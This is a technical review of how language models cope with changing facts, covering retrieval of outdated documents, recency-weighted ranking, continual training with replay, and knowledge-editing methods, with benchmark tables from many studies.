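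*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) comes closest to testing unmarked questions. It uses 225 facts that had changed after February 2026 and includes bare questions about some of them, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for. With its own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the current answer in 93.5% of the cases where it committed to one. Without search, it scored 23.3% on open questions, so it must have searched for most of the bare questions. But every prompt stated the date, which may have reminded it to search.

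A model can also give an outdated answer after searching, especially if it reads only the previews of the results. When asked on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. In another test, with seven model configurations and a fixed set of search results, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model read only the short previews and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened.

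An operator can test whether an assistant recognises time-sensitive questions by sending each question twice, with and without the word "current". The operator leaves the date out of the prompt and adds similar questions whose answers never change. If the assistant searches less often without the word "current", it is relying on the user's wording. If it searches just as often for the questions with fixed answers, it isn't judging time-sensitivity.

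## Answering from retrieved documents that may be old

An assistant that searches before it answers depends less on when its training data ended and more on the age of the pages it finds. Those pages go out of date at different speeds. *Look back, look around* (2021), a paper on web crawling, cites a study that compared web pages weekly for 11 weeks and found that the rate of text change was almost 30% for .com pages and below 10% for .edu pages. A page that never changes may cover a settled subject, or its owner may have stopped maintaining it. Search results often mix old and new pages, so a model can read an outdated page on a question it would have answered correctly from memory.

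### Outdated documents and correct answers

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often this makes a model's answer worse. They expanded the set of medical reversals described earlier to 317 reversals, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. For each reversal, the researchers wrote a question and two short documents in the same format, one giving the current answer and the other the outdated one.

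The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question without any document.
2. If the answer is right, the model gets the outdated document and answers again.
3. The researchers count the share of these answers that are no longer right.

The twelve models mentioned earlier answered only the medical questions, and without documents. The comparison between domains covers four open-weight models. In the main version of the test, the prompt called the outdated document the "most current" one and told the model to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge. For the two smaller models, the table also shows a neutral version, which gave only the document and its year. The figures are the percentages of correct answers that became wrong:

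| Domain | Qwen2.5-72B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-70B, told to follow | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 85 | 91 | 76 | 36 | 66 | 30 |
| Law | 61 | 35 | 62 | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Platform policy | 41 | 41 | 54 | 41 | 42 | 15 |
| Software | 25 | 17 | 35 | 29 | 29 | 16 |

The high figures partly reflect models following instructions, since the prompt told them to use the document. They still matter in practice, because operators may well tell a model to rely on the documents to stop it from inventing answers.

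A newer model, GPT-5.5, did no better on medicine. It answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without documents, but after reading an outdated document it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%) and 12 of its 46 correct legal answers. The software and policy samples had fewer than 20 questions each.

The models had no general difficulty using documents. When six open-weight models read the current medical document instead, they kept all their correct answers and corrected 97–100% of their earlier errors.

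### Why medicine fared worst and software best

Much of medicine's lead comes from the instruction to follow the document, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's medical figure by 40 points but its software figure by only 6. With the neutral prompt, Qwen did worse on law and platform policy than on medicine, while Llama did worst on medicine.

The software figures are low even under pressure, perhaps because software and medicine record their changes differently. When a library drops a function, error messages, migration guides and forum answers name both the old function and its replacement, so a model that has read them may recognise the old one as obsolete. In medicine, some patients usually still receive a treatment after it is withdrawn, so a document that recommends it looks plausible. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the software figures come from only 38 to 48 questions per model.

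### Telling the model when a document stopped applying

A document's date shows when somebody wrote it, but not whether it still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction, using 50 reversals for which official sources give the date of the change. They gave each model the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with a question dated after it. A model that used the dates properly would give the old answer first and the new answer second.

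When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When it also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50, and Llama in 47 or 50 depending on the format. The models with seven and eight billion weights improved much less. The large models can therefore compare two dates reliably, but the prompt needs to state when the document stops being valid.

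Asking a model whether a document is out of date is not a reliable way to find out. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered "uncertain" for 76 of the 87 outdated ones.

The researchers also tried to filter out old documents before the model read them. For each question, the collection held one current and two outdated documents, and a program ranked the results:

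score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions being superseded

Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the collection gets 0 and the newest gets 1. With correct dates, this ranking lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points across two models and two domains:

| Domain and model | Ranked by similarity alone | Ranked by the new score |
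|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

More than half of the answers were still wrong. These figures, unlike the earlier ones, look like shares of all the questions, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. The rescaling may also weaken the ranking. If a collection spans 30 years, a document two years newer gains only 0.5 × 2/30 = 0.03 points, which a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh. The gains nearly disappeared without dates, and the program never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

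Outdated search results can lower a model's performance even when the current page is also retrieved. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test from monthly changes to Wikipedia. They gave three open models the current date, the date of each document's last edit and an instruction to prefer the newest information, but adding an outdated passage to the current one still lowered performance by at least 20%.

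### Events of 2024 and 2025

Questions about a sequence of changes are harder, because the model may need several documents from different dates. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a benchmark from 513 dated facts in ten domains, including company leadership, sports transfers, product releases, disease outbreaks and economic policy. All the facts date from between January 2024 and October 2025, after the training of the three models tested. There are five types of question:

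- **Historical** (111 questions). Who was the richest person in the world in March 2014?
- **One date** (513). Who was the richest on 20 August 2025?
- **Several dates** (218). Who held the title at any point in 2024?
- **Several sources** (59). Which company's share price cost Elon Musk the title on 10 September 2025?
- **Commonsense** (817). These come from TruthfulQA and don't depend on the new facts.

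The researchers compared plain retrieval with two ways of changing the weights. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights on the new facts, and knowledge editing alters the existing weights that are linked to individual facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the strongest and weakest of three editing methods on one-date questions:

| Model and method | Historical | One date | Several dates | Several sources | Commonsense |
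|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| Llama, LoRA fine-tuning | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Llama, editing with WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| Llama, editing with ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Llama, plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Llama, Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 | 51 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 61 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 10 | 87 | 50 | 25 | 65 |
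| GPT-4o, Chronos | 64 | 96 | 67 | 71 | 71 |

Llama learned many single facts from fine-tuning, but it lost some of its older knowledge and could rarely combine the new facts. It learned almost nothing from editing. After the editing method WISE had applied every change in who held the title of richest person, the model answered "Elon Musk" for five different dates. Three of those answers were wrong because later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

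Plain retrieval did far better on current facts, but GPT-4o's score on historical questions fell from 61% to 10%. Most of that drop happened because the collection contained nothing from before 2024 and the prompt told the model to use only the retrieved facts. An operator who combines a collection of recent news with that instruction would see the same loss on historical questions.

Chronos, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, works as follows:

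1. The model extracts the people, things and dates from the question.
2. A search ranks the stored facts by similarity and by closeness to those dates.
3. The model adds relevant older facts from memory and either adds more facts or runs a follow-up search.
4. A program sorts everything by date and links facts about the same person or thing, and the model answers from this timeline.

The step that draws on memory accounts for nearly all of the recovery on history. Without that step, GPT-4o's historical score dropped to 6%. Replacing the time-aware search with an ordinary one lowered scores by 4 points on one-date questions and by 12 points on questions that needed several sources.

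### The time score

The ranking in step 2 uses two formulas:

TimeScore = exp(−Δ / τ)

Score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × TimeScore

Δ is the number of days between a fact's date and the period in the question, or zero if the fact falls within that period. The constant τ is 180 days, so the time score halves about every 125 days.

For the question about 20 August 2025, the right answer comes from the stored fact that Musk regained the title on 8 June 2024. That was 438 days earlier, so the fact's time score is exp(−438/180) = 0.09. Larry Ellison took the title on 10 September 2025, 21 days after the date in the question, and that fact scores exp(−21/180) = 0.89. If both facts match the question equally well, the formula ranks Ellison first, although he did not yet hold the title on 20 August. Chronos can still answer correctly because it retrieves four facts and sorts them by date. A system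 that read only the top result would instead need to choose the latest fact dated on or before the day in question.

### Why one decay constant does not fit every domain

A constant of 180 days gives every one-year-old document a time score of 0.13 when the question is about today. The half-lives from earlier in the report imply very different chances that the document is still right. The figures assume a constant rate of change:

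| Kind of fact | Half-life | Chance it is still right after a year | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of a past event | None | Nearly 100% | 0.13 |
| Findings of a systematic review | 5.5 years | 88% | 0.13 |
| Questions whose answers can change | 3.1 years | 80% | 0.13 |
| COVID-19 drug recommendations | 335 days | 47% | 0.13 |
| Latest version of pandas | About 5 weeks | Under 1% | 0.13 |

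With the Chronos weights, a one-year-old page needs a similarity about 0.29 higher than that of a page written today to rank equally. On a question about the Treaty of Paris, this penalty could push a good history page below a new page that barely mentions the treaty. On a question about the latest version of pandas, the penalty is too weak, because a month-old page needs a similarity only 0.05 higher.

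*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested decay rates on records from 100 hospital patients and found that the best rate depended on the type of record. Retrieval worked best with no decay for diagnoses, a rate of 0.001 for prescriptions and vital signs, and a rate of 0.05 for laboratory results. The low rate for vital signs is surprising, since a blood pressure reading soon goes out of date. Retrieval worked poorly for vital signs at every rate tested.

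Many questions about news concern a past date, so the newest article is often the wrong one to use. On 897 news questions, ranking retrieved articles by recency lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%, while ranking them by closeness to the right date raised it to 48.8%. That gain shrank from 3.8 points to 0.9 when the system had to work out the date from the question.

Recency settings that work on one collection of documents can fail on another. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, used a half-life of 14 days for security data. On a log of 849,579 computer logons, the default settings never retrieved the newest relevant entry until Grofsky changed the weight given to recency. Grofsky recommends a shorter half-life for breaking news and a longer one for technical documentation.

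### Software documentation

Ranking software documentation by age, even with a well-chosen half-life, can favour the wrong version. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary search system about an argument of a PyTorch function in version 2.0. The argument was added in 2.1, so the pages for later versions described it and ranked above the 2.0 page, which came last of seven. Restricting the search to the right version, in an index organised by version, raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points. Most of the gain required only a version label on each page.

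Documentation also moves. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of ten code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025, all related to LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. LangChain's own repository shrank from 11,037 pieces of text to 3,628, while the repository for Chroma, a database, more than doubled.

The researchers tested whether 203 Stack Overflow questions could still be answered from the 2025 collection. They split the accepted answers into 640 key facts and asked a language model which documents supported each one. The collection supported all but one fact, so 202 of the 203 questions remained answerable by this measure. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 51% to 25%, and related projects such as LlamaIndex made up the difference. For one question about an import error, the number of supporting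 documents rose from 12 to 26, spread over six repositories.

This result is narrower than it sounds because a document counts as support if it agrees with the old answer, even if that answer no longer works with the current release. The researchers also searched with the answers, which a user doesn't have. Kuissi and colleagues warn that a collection like Wikipedia may behave differently, because the answers there can change.

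The ranking of 14 search methods stayed similar between the two years, with a correlation of 0.98 on one measure and 0.69 on another, where 1 means an identical order. An old test can still help an operator choose a search method if someone judges the documents again.

### What to check in a collection

A retrieved page can carry the date it was written, the date it was last edited and the date a crawler copied it. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), Oh, Jwa and colleagues gave models an old and a new version of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date, and swapped only the copying dates, which were one day apart. When the old version's copying date matched the date in the question, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%, and four other open models lost 38 to 51 points. Telling the models to ignore the copying date barely helped. GPT-6 Astra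 and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects. Operators who use an open model should leave copying dates out of the prompt.

Dates also affect how models rank passages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), made-up publication dates were enough to move passages up the rankings of all seven models tested.

The most useful label for a retrieved document is the period during which it applied, since the large models in the 50-reversal test used that label almost perfectly. Marking a document "superseded" is not enough, because old answers can become right again. Musk, for example, regained the richest-person title twice in the benchmark's data. In law, as *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) points out, an old rule stays correct for its own period, so someone who files a late tax return for 2023 needs the 2023 rules.

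If documents go out of date at a constant rate, one with a half-life of h has a 90% chance of still being right at an age of 0.15 × h. That age is about ten months for systematic reviews, just under six months for changeable general facts and seven weeks for COVID-19 drug advice. An older document may still be right, but the system should look for a newer one before using it. For facts that change on a schedule, the system should check the schedule rather than rely on the document's age.

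| Domain | Documents to prefer | Label to store |
|---|---|---|
| Settled history | The best match, whatever its age | Publication date, for claims such as "oldest known" |
| Office-holders and records | The latest one that applied on the date in question | Start and end dates |
| Medical guidance | The current edition, checked again after its window | Edition and withdrawal date |
| Law | The text in force when the events took place | Dates of effect and repeal |
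| Software | Pages for the installed version | Version number |
| News and prices | The period in question, or the last few days if it names none | Time of publication |

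## Retraining a model when domains change at different speeds

When a system doesn't search, the model still answers from old knowledge. A developer can update the weights by training a new model from scratch on old and new text together, but this repeats the training on the large part of the text that has not changed. Continuing to train the existing model on new text takes much less compute. Editing takes even less, because it replaces one fact at a time.

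The methods that need less compute can make the model forget what it learned before. The usual protection is replay, which mixes older data into the new training data. But when the amount of training is fixed, each old page takes the place of a new one. The best share of old text may differ between domains that change at different speeds.

### A model updated with 114 web crawls

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated a developer who keeps updating one model for 11 years. They used 114 monthly crawls from Common Crawl, dated May 2013 to July 2024, and mostly trained models with three billion weights. In the larger runs, a model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl and then about 3 billion from each later one. After the updates, they measured the model's perplexity on unseen pages from past, current and future months.

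Some months' pages are easier to predict than others, so the raw figures aren't comparable. The researchers therefore subtracted the result of a reference model, which they had trained from scratch on all the months up to July 2024:

regret(i, j) = ln PPL(model after month i, pages of month j) − ln PPL(reference model, pages of month j)

If the updated model has a perplexity of 11 on a month's pages and the reference model has 10, the regret is ln(11/10), or about 0.095. Zero means that the two are equally good, and a negative figure means that the updated model is better. Averaging over all pairs of months gives one score each for past, current and future pages:

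| Training method | Tokens | Past months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, no replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Continued, equal replay of all months | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Continued, half new and half old text, shrinking steps | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Seven models from scratch | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

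Without replay, the model did best on current pages and forgot the most. With equal replay, every month so far supplied the same amount of text, so the newest month made up less than 1% of the last update. The best compromise took half of each update from the current month and spread the other half over all earlier months. This method also used smaller training steps with each successive update.

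That compromise matched or beat the seven models trained from scratch about two years apart, using 2.6 times less compute. But training the July 2024 model alone from scratch took only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued run. When the researchers limited continued training to the same 220 billion tokens, the compromise did worse than the seven models on all three scores. Continued training therefore saves compute for a developer who wants frequent new versions, but may use more for one who wants a single model.

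### Where replay helps and where it hurts

The web as a whole hides large differences between domains. Li and colleagues also tested the models on accepted answers from two question-and-answer sites, Stack Overflow for programming and the Mathematics site of the same network, and on the official documentation of successive NumPy and PyTorch releases. The table shows regret for the 440-billion-token runs:

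| Test | No replay: past | No replay: current | No replay: future | Equal replay: past | Equal replay: current | Equal replay: future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.022 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.176 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.238 |

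Replaying old text improved every score on mathematics and NumPy and worsened every score on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. The largest difference was on the documentation of past PyTorch releases, where perplexity (lower is better) was 2% below the reference model's without replay and 11% above it with equal replay.

The researchers attribute the reversal to the useful text for each domain dating from a different period. PyTorch came out in 2016, so crawls from 2013 to 2015 contain nothing about it, yet equal replay gives them as much weight as the newest ones. NumPy's history goes back to 1995, and it appears most prominently in earlier crawls. A model trained without replay improved on NumPy until 2016 and then gradually got worse at it. For mathematics, the crawls before February 2016 were the most useful.

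The seven models trained from scratch support this account. Their average regret on past mathematics answers was −0.025, so the earlier models must have predicted these answers better than the July 2024 model did, even though they were trained on fewer tokens. More recent crawls apparently contained less useful mathematics.

Speed of change matters too, but it can't fully explain when replaying old text helps. At least a third of NumPy's functions changed across the versions that *LibEvoBench* covers, and NumPy still benefited from replay. A developer who set the share of old text by speed of change alone would include too little for NumPy.

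### An odd result on Wikipedia

Replay should help most with facts that never change, but the evidence is mixed. On Wikipedia pages from the crawls, equal replay cut the regret for past months from 0.029 to 0.003. A second test used complete copies of Wikipedia, keeping only passages that stayed the same from one copy to the next and scoring only the proper nouns. In that test, equal replay cut the regret for past months only from 0.026 to 0.014, while shrinking the training steps without any replay cut it to 0.010.

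A likely reason is that new crawls repeat old facts. A page from 2022 can name the signatories of a 1783 treaty as well as a page from 2014 can, so a model trained on newer text still sees the fact. The results fit this explanation, since the models often did best on a month's passages years after training on that month's crawl. But if only three web pages describe a provincial rebellion and those pages go offline, later crawls can't repeat what they said.

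The study also relies on perplexity throughout, because the models scored too low on its question-and-answer tests to reveal trends. Models with one billion weights forgot more than those with three billion, so larger ones may need less replay. No method of continued training matched retraining from scratch on every test.

### Scientific fields

*ScienceMeter* (2025) measures forgetting through claims from research papers. It uses papers in ten fields from before a model's cutoff and newer papers that cite them. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim the paper supports and one it does not. A model "knows" a claim if it judges the claim correctly and with confidence. The researchers trained the model on the abstracts of the new papers, then counted how many old claims it still knew (preservation) and how many new ones it had learned (acquisition).

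In computer science, the field tested most thoroughly, the best methods preserved 85.9% of old claims and acquired 71.7% of new ones on average. The comparison between fields used one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one training method. The model preserved over 90% of its knowledge in political science but only 72% in materials science.

The researchers suspected that knowledge of fast-moving fields is harder to preserve. They sampled 1,000 papers from each field over the same period and measured the field's volatility by the papers' average number of citations. Volatility had a correlation of −0.709 with preservation, so the model tended to forget more in fields whose papers attract more citations. The researchers also counted how often each field's specialist terms appear in a large collection of training text, but this frequency was only weakly related to acquisition.

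Ten fields are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to −0.93. Citation counts also depend on how many people work in a field and how long their reference lists are, so a much-cited field isn't necessarily one whose findings soon change. Counting the claims that later papers contradicted would be a better test of how fast findings change. Since the training included no replay, the results can't show whether replaying old materials science papers would have closed the gap.

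### Spacing the review of old material

Replay can also treat each text separately. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, borrowed a method from flash-card programs, which show a card again after a longer gap each time the learner remembers it:

1. When a text comes up in training, the program converts the model's perplexity on it into a grade from 0 to 5.
2. If the grade is below 3, the text comes back at the next training step.
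3. Otherwise it comes back after 1 step, then after 6, and then after the previous gap multiplied by an "ease factor". The factor starts at 2.5, rises after a grade of 5 and falls after a grade of 3 or below.

A text that always gets a 4 keeps its factor of 2.5, so its gaps are 1, 6, 15 and 38 steps. The method schedules new texts in the same way. Old texts take up at most a fifth of each batch unless too few new ones are due.

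The researchers updated two small models on changes to Wikipedia and, separately, on recent computer code. This table shows the percentage of correct answers after the Wikipedia update on questions from the old articles, along with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which the update should not have affected:

| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B, old articles | Llama 3.2 3B, old articles | Llama 3.2 3B, school mathematics |
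|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3 | 50.2 | 77.6 |
| New text only | 11.7 | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| One fifth old text, picked at random | 25.2 | 46.2 | 6.8 |
| One fifth old text, spaced | 49.0 | 51.6 | 76.7 |

Spaced review preserved nearly everything, while random replay hurt mathematics performance more than no replay did. On code, spaced review also gave both models their best combined score on old and new questions.

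These results need repeating before anyone relies on them. Each training run was done only once, so the drop to 6.8% could come from a single bad run. The questions follow the format of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. TinyLlama scored far below that after training on new text only, which suggests that it had lost some facts and also the ability to answer in the required form. Its best score on code, 22.6%, was also no better than guessing. The method was also sensitive to the amount of old text. With a fifth of old text, TinyLlama kept 49.6% on the old articles in a separate test, but with a twentieth or a third it kept only about 23%.

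### Editing facts one at a time

ROME, an early editing method, finds the layers where a model retrieves a fact about a subject and changes the weights there so that the model gives a new answer. It replaces the old answer as if it were a mistake, even though that answer is still correct for its own period. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models could still give the old answer, using 8,820 dated series of facts such as successive heads of government. After one ROME edit, the model GPT-J gave the new answer to 99.99% of questions about the new period but the old answer to only 2.4% of questions about the old one. The test included only facts that GPT-J could recall before the edit, so the edits had made it lose knowledge it already had.

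Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, found a reason for this in Llama 3 8B. At the point where ROME and similar methods edit the model, its activations for a subject are almost the same whatever date the question gives, and the date takes effect only in later layers. An edit at that point therefore affects questions about 2019 and 2025 alike.

Their method keeps the edit in the same place but picks a change that works for several questions at once: one with the new date, one with the old date and one with no date, which should get the new answer. The later layers then use the date to pick between the two. They compared it with other editors on 1,000 real changes since 2023, in batches of 100. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

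| Method | New answer, dated question | New answer, undated question | Old answer, dated question | Both dated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 34.1 | 49.6 | 19.4 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 37.4 |

PRISM Edit was the best of these, but it got both answers right for little more than a third of the facts. The third column doesn't measure what the model retained, because the researchers gave every editor the old answer as well as the new one. Someone who uses this method to add a new governor also has to supply the previous one. The researchers did not test facts with three or more successive answers.

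ROME's zeros show that many edits in a row can ruin a model. *BetaEdit* (2026) traces the damage to the total change in the weights, which grows with every edit until the model's general abilities fail. Choosing new edits that overlap less with earlier ones keeps that total smaller. AlphaEdit tries to protect unrelated knowledge, but *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that 1,000 successive edits with it reduced Qwen2.5-7B to guessing on MMLU. The same paper found that editing can change how much a model trusts a document, even on unedited facts, so an operator who combines editing with retrieval should test the two together.

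Newer editing methods keep working through more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), three of them, including RLEdit, largely kept a model's general abilities over long sequences of edits, while several others collapsed. But a model can keep its general abilities and still lose earlier edits. *HiEdit* (2026) shows examples in which fine-tuning, AlphaEdit and RLEdit gave broken output or lost edits, especially early ones, after thousands of edits. Its method, which picks different layers for different facts, still worked on the examples after 20,000 edits.

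Even 20,000 edits would not keep a model current for long. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and extracted 506,035 changed or added facts, about 100,000 a month. At that rate, 20,000 edits cover six days. Many of the additions concern old subjects, such as who taught Omar Khayyám, so fewer facts actually changed. The researchers found that, at this scale, retrieval could do better than editing, as could ordinary fine-tuning combined with averaging the weights of old and new models. Retrieval also did better in the test on events of 2024 and 2025 described earlier.

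Editing therefore suits a short list of important corrections. The MuLan result came from corrections in the prompt, so it doesn't show that changeable facts are the easiest to edit.

### An update schedule for each domain

The age limits given earlier for rechecking documents also suggest how often each domain needs new training text. The limit for changeable general facts was just under six months, and about half of that has already passed when a model is released three months after its training data ends. For the latest version of pandas, the same calculation gives five days. No training schedule can match that, so models should look up version numbers in a registry.

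Updating each domain on its own timetable would not work, however, because training on one domain alone risks forgetting the others. It makes more sense to update everything together, as often as the fastest domain worth training on requires, and to vary the amount of old text by domain:

| Domain | Old text to include in each update | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Equal amounts from every year | Direct, from *TiC-LM* |
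| Settled history | Mainly rare subjects that new pages don't repeat | Indirect, from the unchanged Wikipedia passages |
| Long-established libraries, such as NumPy | About half | Direct, from *TiC-LM* |
| Younger libraries, such as PyTorch | Little, and nothing from before the library existed | Direct, from *TiC-LM* |
| Office-holders | Old and new answers, both with dates | Indirect, from the editing studies |
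| Fast-moving sciences | More than for slower fields | Weak, from *ScienceMeter* |

The "direct" evidence comes from models that used one mixture for all domains. Nobody in these studies trained a model with a different mixture for each domain, and the gains from each might not add together, since more old mathematics leaves less room for new PyTorch documentation.

The closest test is *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the training program sets the mixture of old and new texts itself. It scores each new text by the model's current loss (the logarithm of perplexity) minus the loss of a specialist model that has already learned the new domain. It scores each old text by the current loss minus the original model's loss, which shows how much the model has forgotten. It then puts the highest-scoring texts, old or new, into the next batch.

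Suppose a new page has a loss of 2.4 and the specialist's loss on it is 1.9, so the page scores the difference, 0.5. An old encyclopedia page whose loss has risen from 1.9 to 2.3 scores 0.4, and an old mathematics page whose loss is still 1.5 scores 0. If the batch has room for two pages, the mathematics page is left out of it.

The researchers used this method to train models on legal and German text. Replay started at zero and rose to between 19% and 32% of the batch by the end. In the German run with a 12-billion-weight model, the kinds of text the model forgot most appeared in replay at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data, while textbook mathematics appeared less often than its share. For the same progress on legal text, the 12-billion-weight model forgot 43% less than with a fixed 10% of replay. A well-chosen fixed share often worked almost as well, so the main benefit is that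 developers don't have to search for that share.

The models in this test were learning a new field or language, and the old text about other subjects was still correct. When a model is updated with newer text, some of the old text is wrong. If a model learns that Josh Shapiro governs Pennsylvania, its loss rises on an old page that names Tom Wolf as the current governor. The program would count that as forgetting and train the model on the page again, which would reteach the outdated answer. Spaced review has the same weakness, because it also brings back texts with high perplexity.

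Before replaying old text, a developer could remove pages that a newer version has replaced, or add the date to each page so that the model can learn both the old and new answers. Li and colleagues list dated training documents, filtered replay and replay shares that adapt during training as future work. With their crawls and tests, researchers could train two models on the same number of tokens, one with a single share of old text and one with a separate share for each domain, and compare their answers to dated questions.
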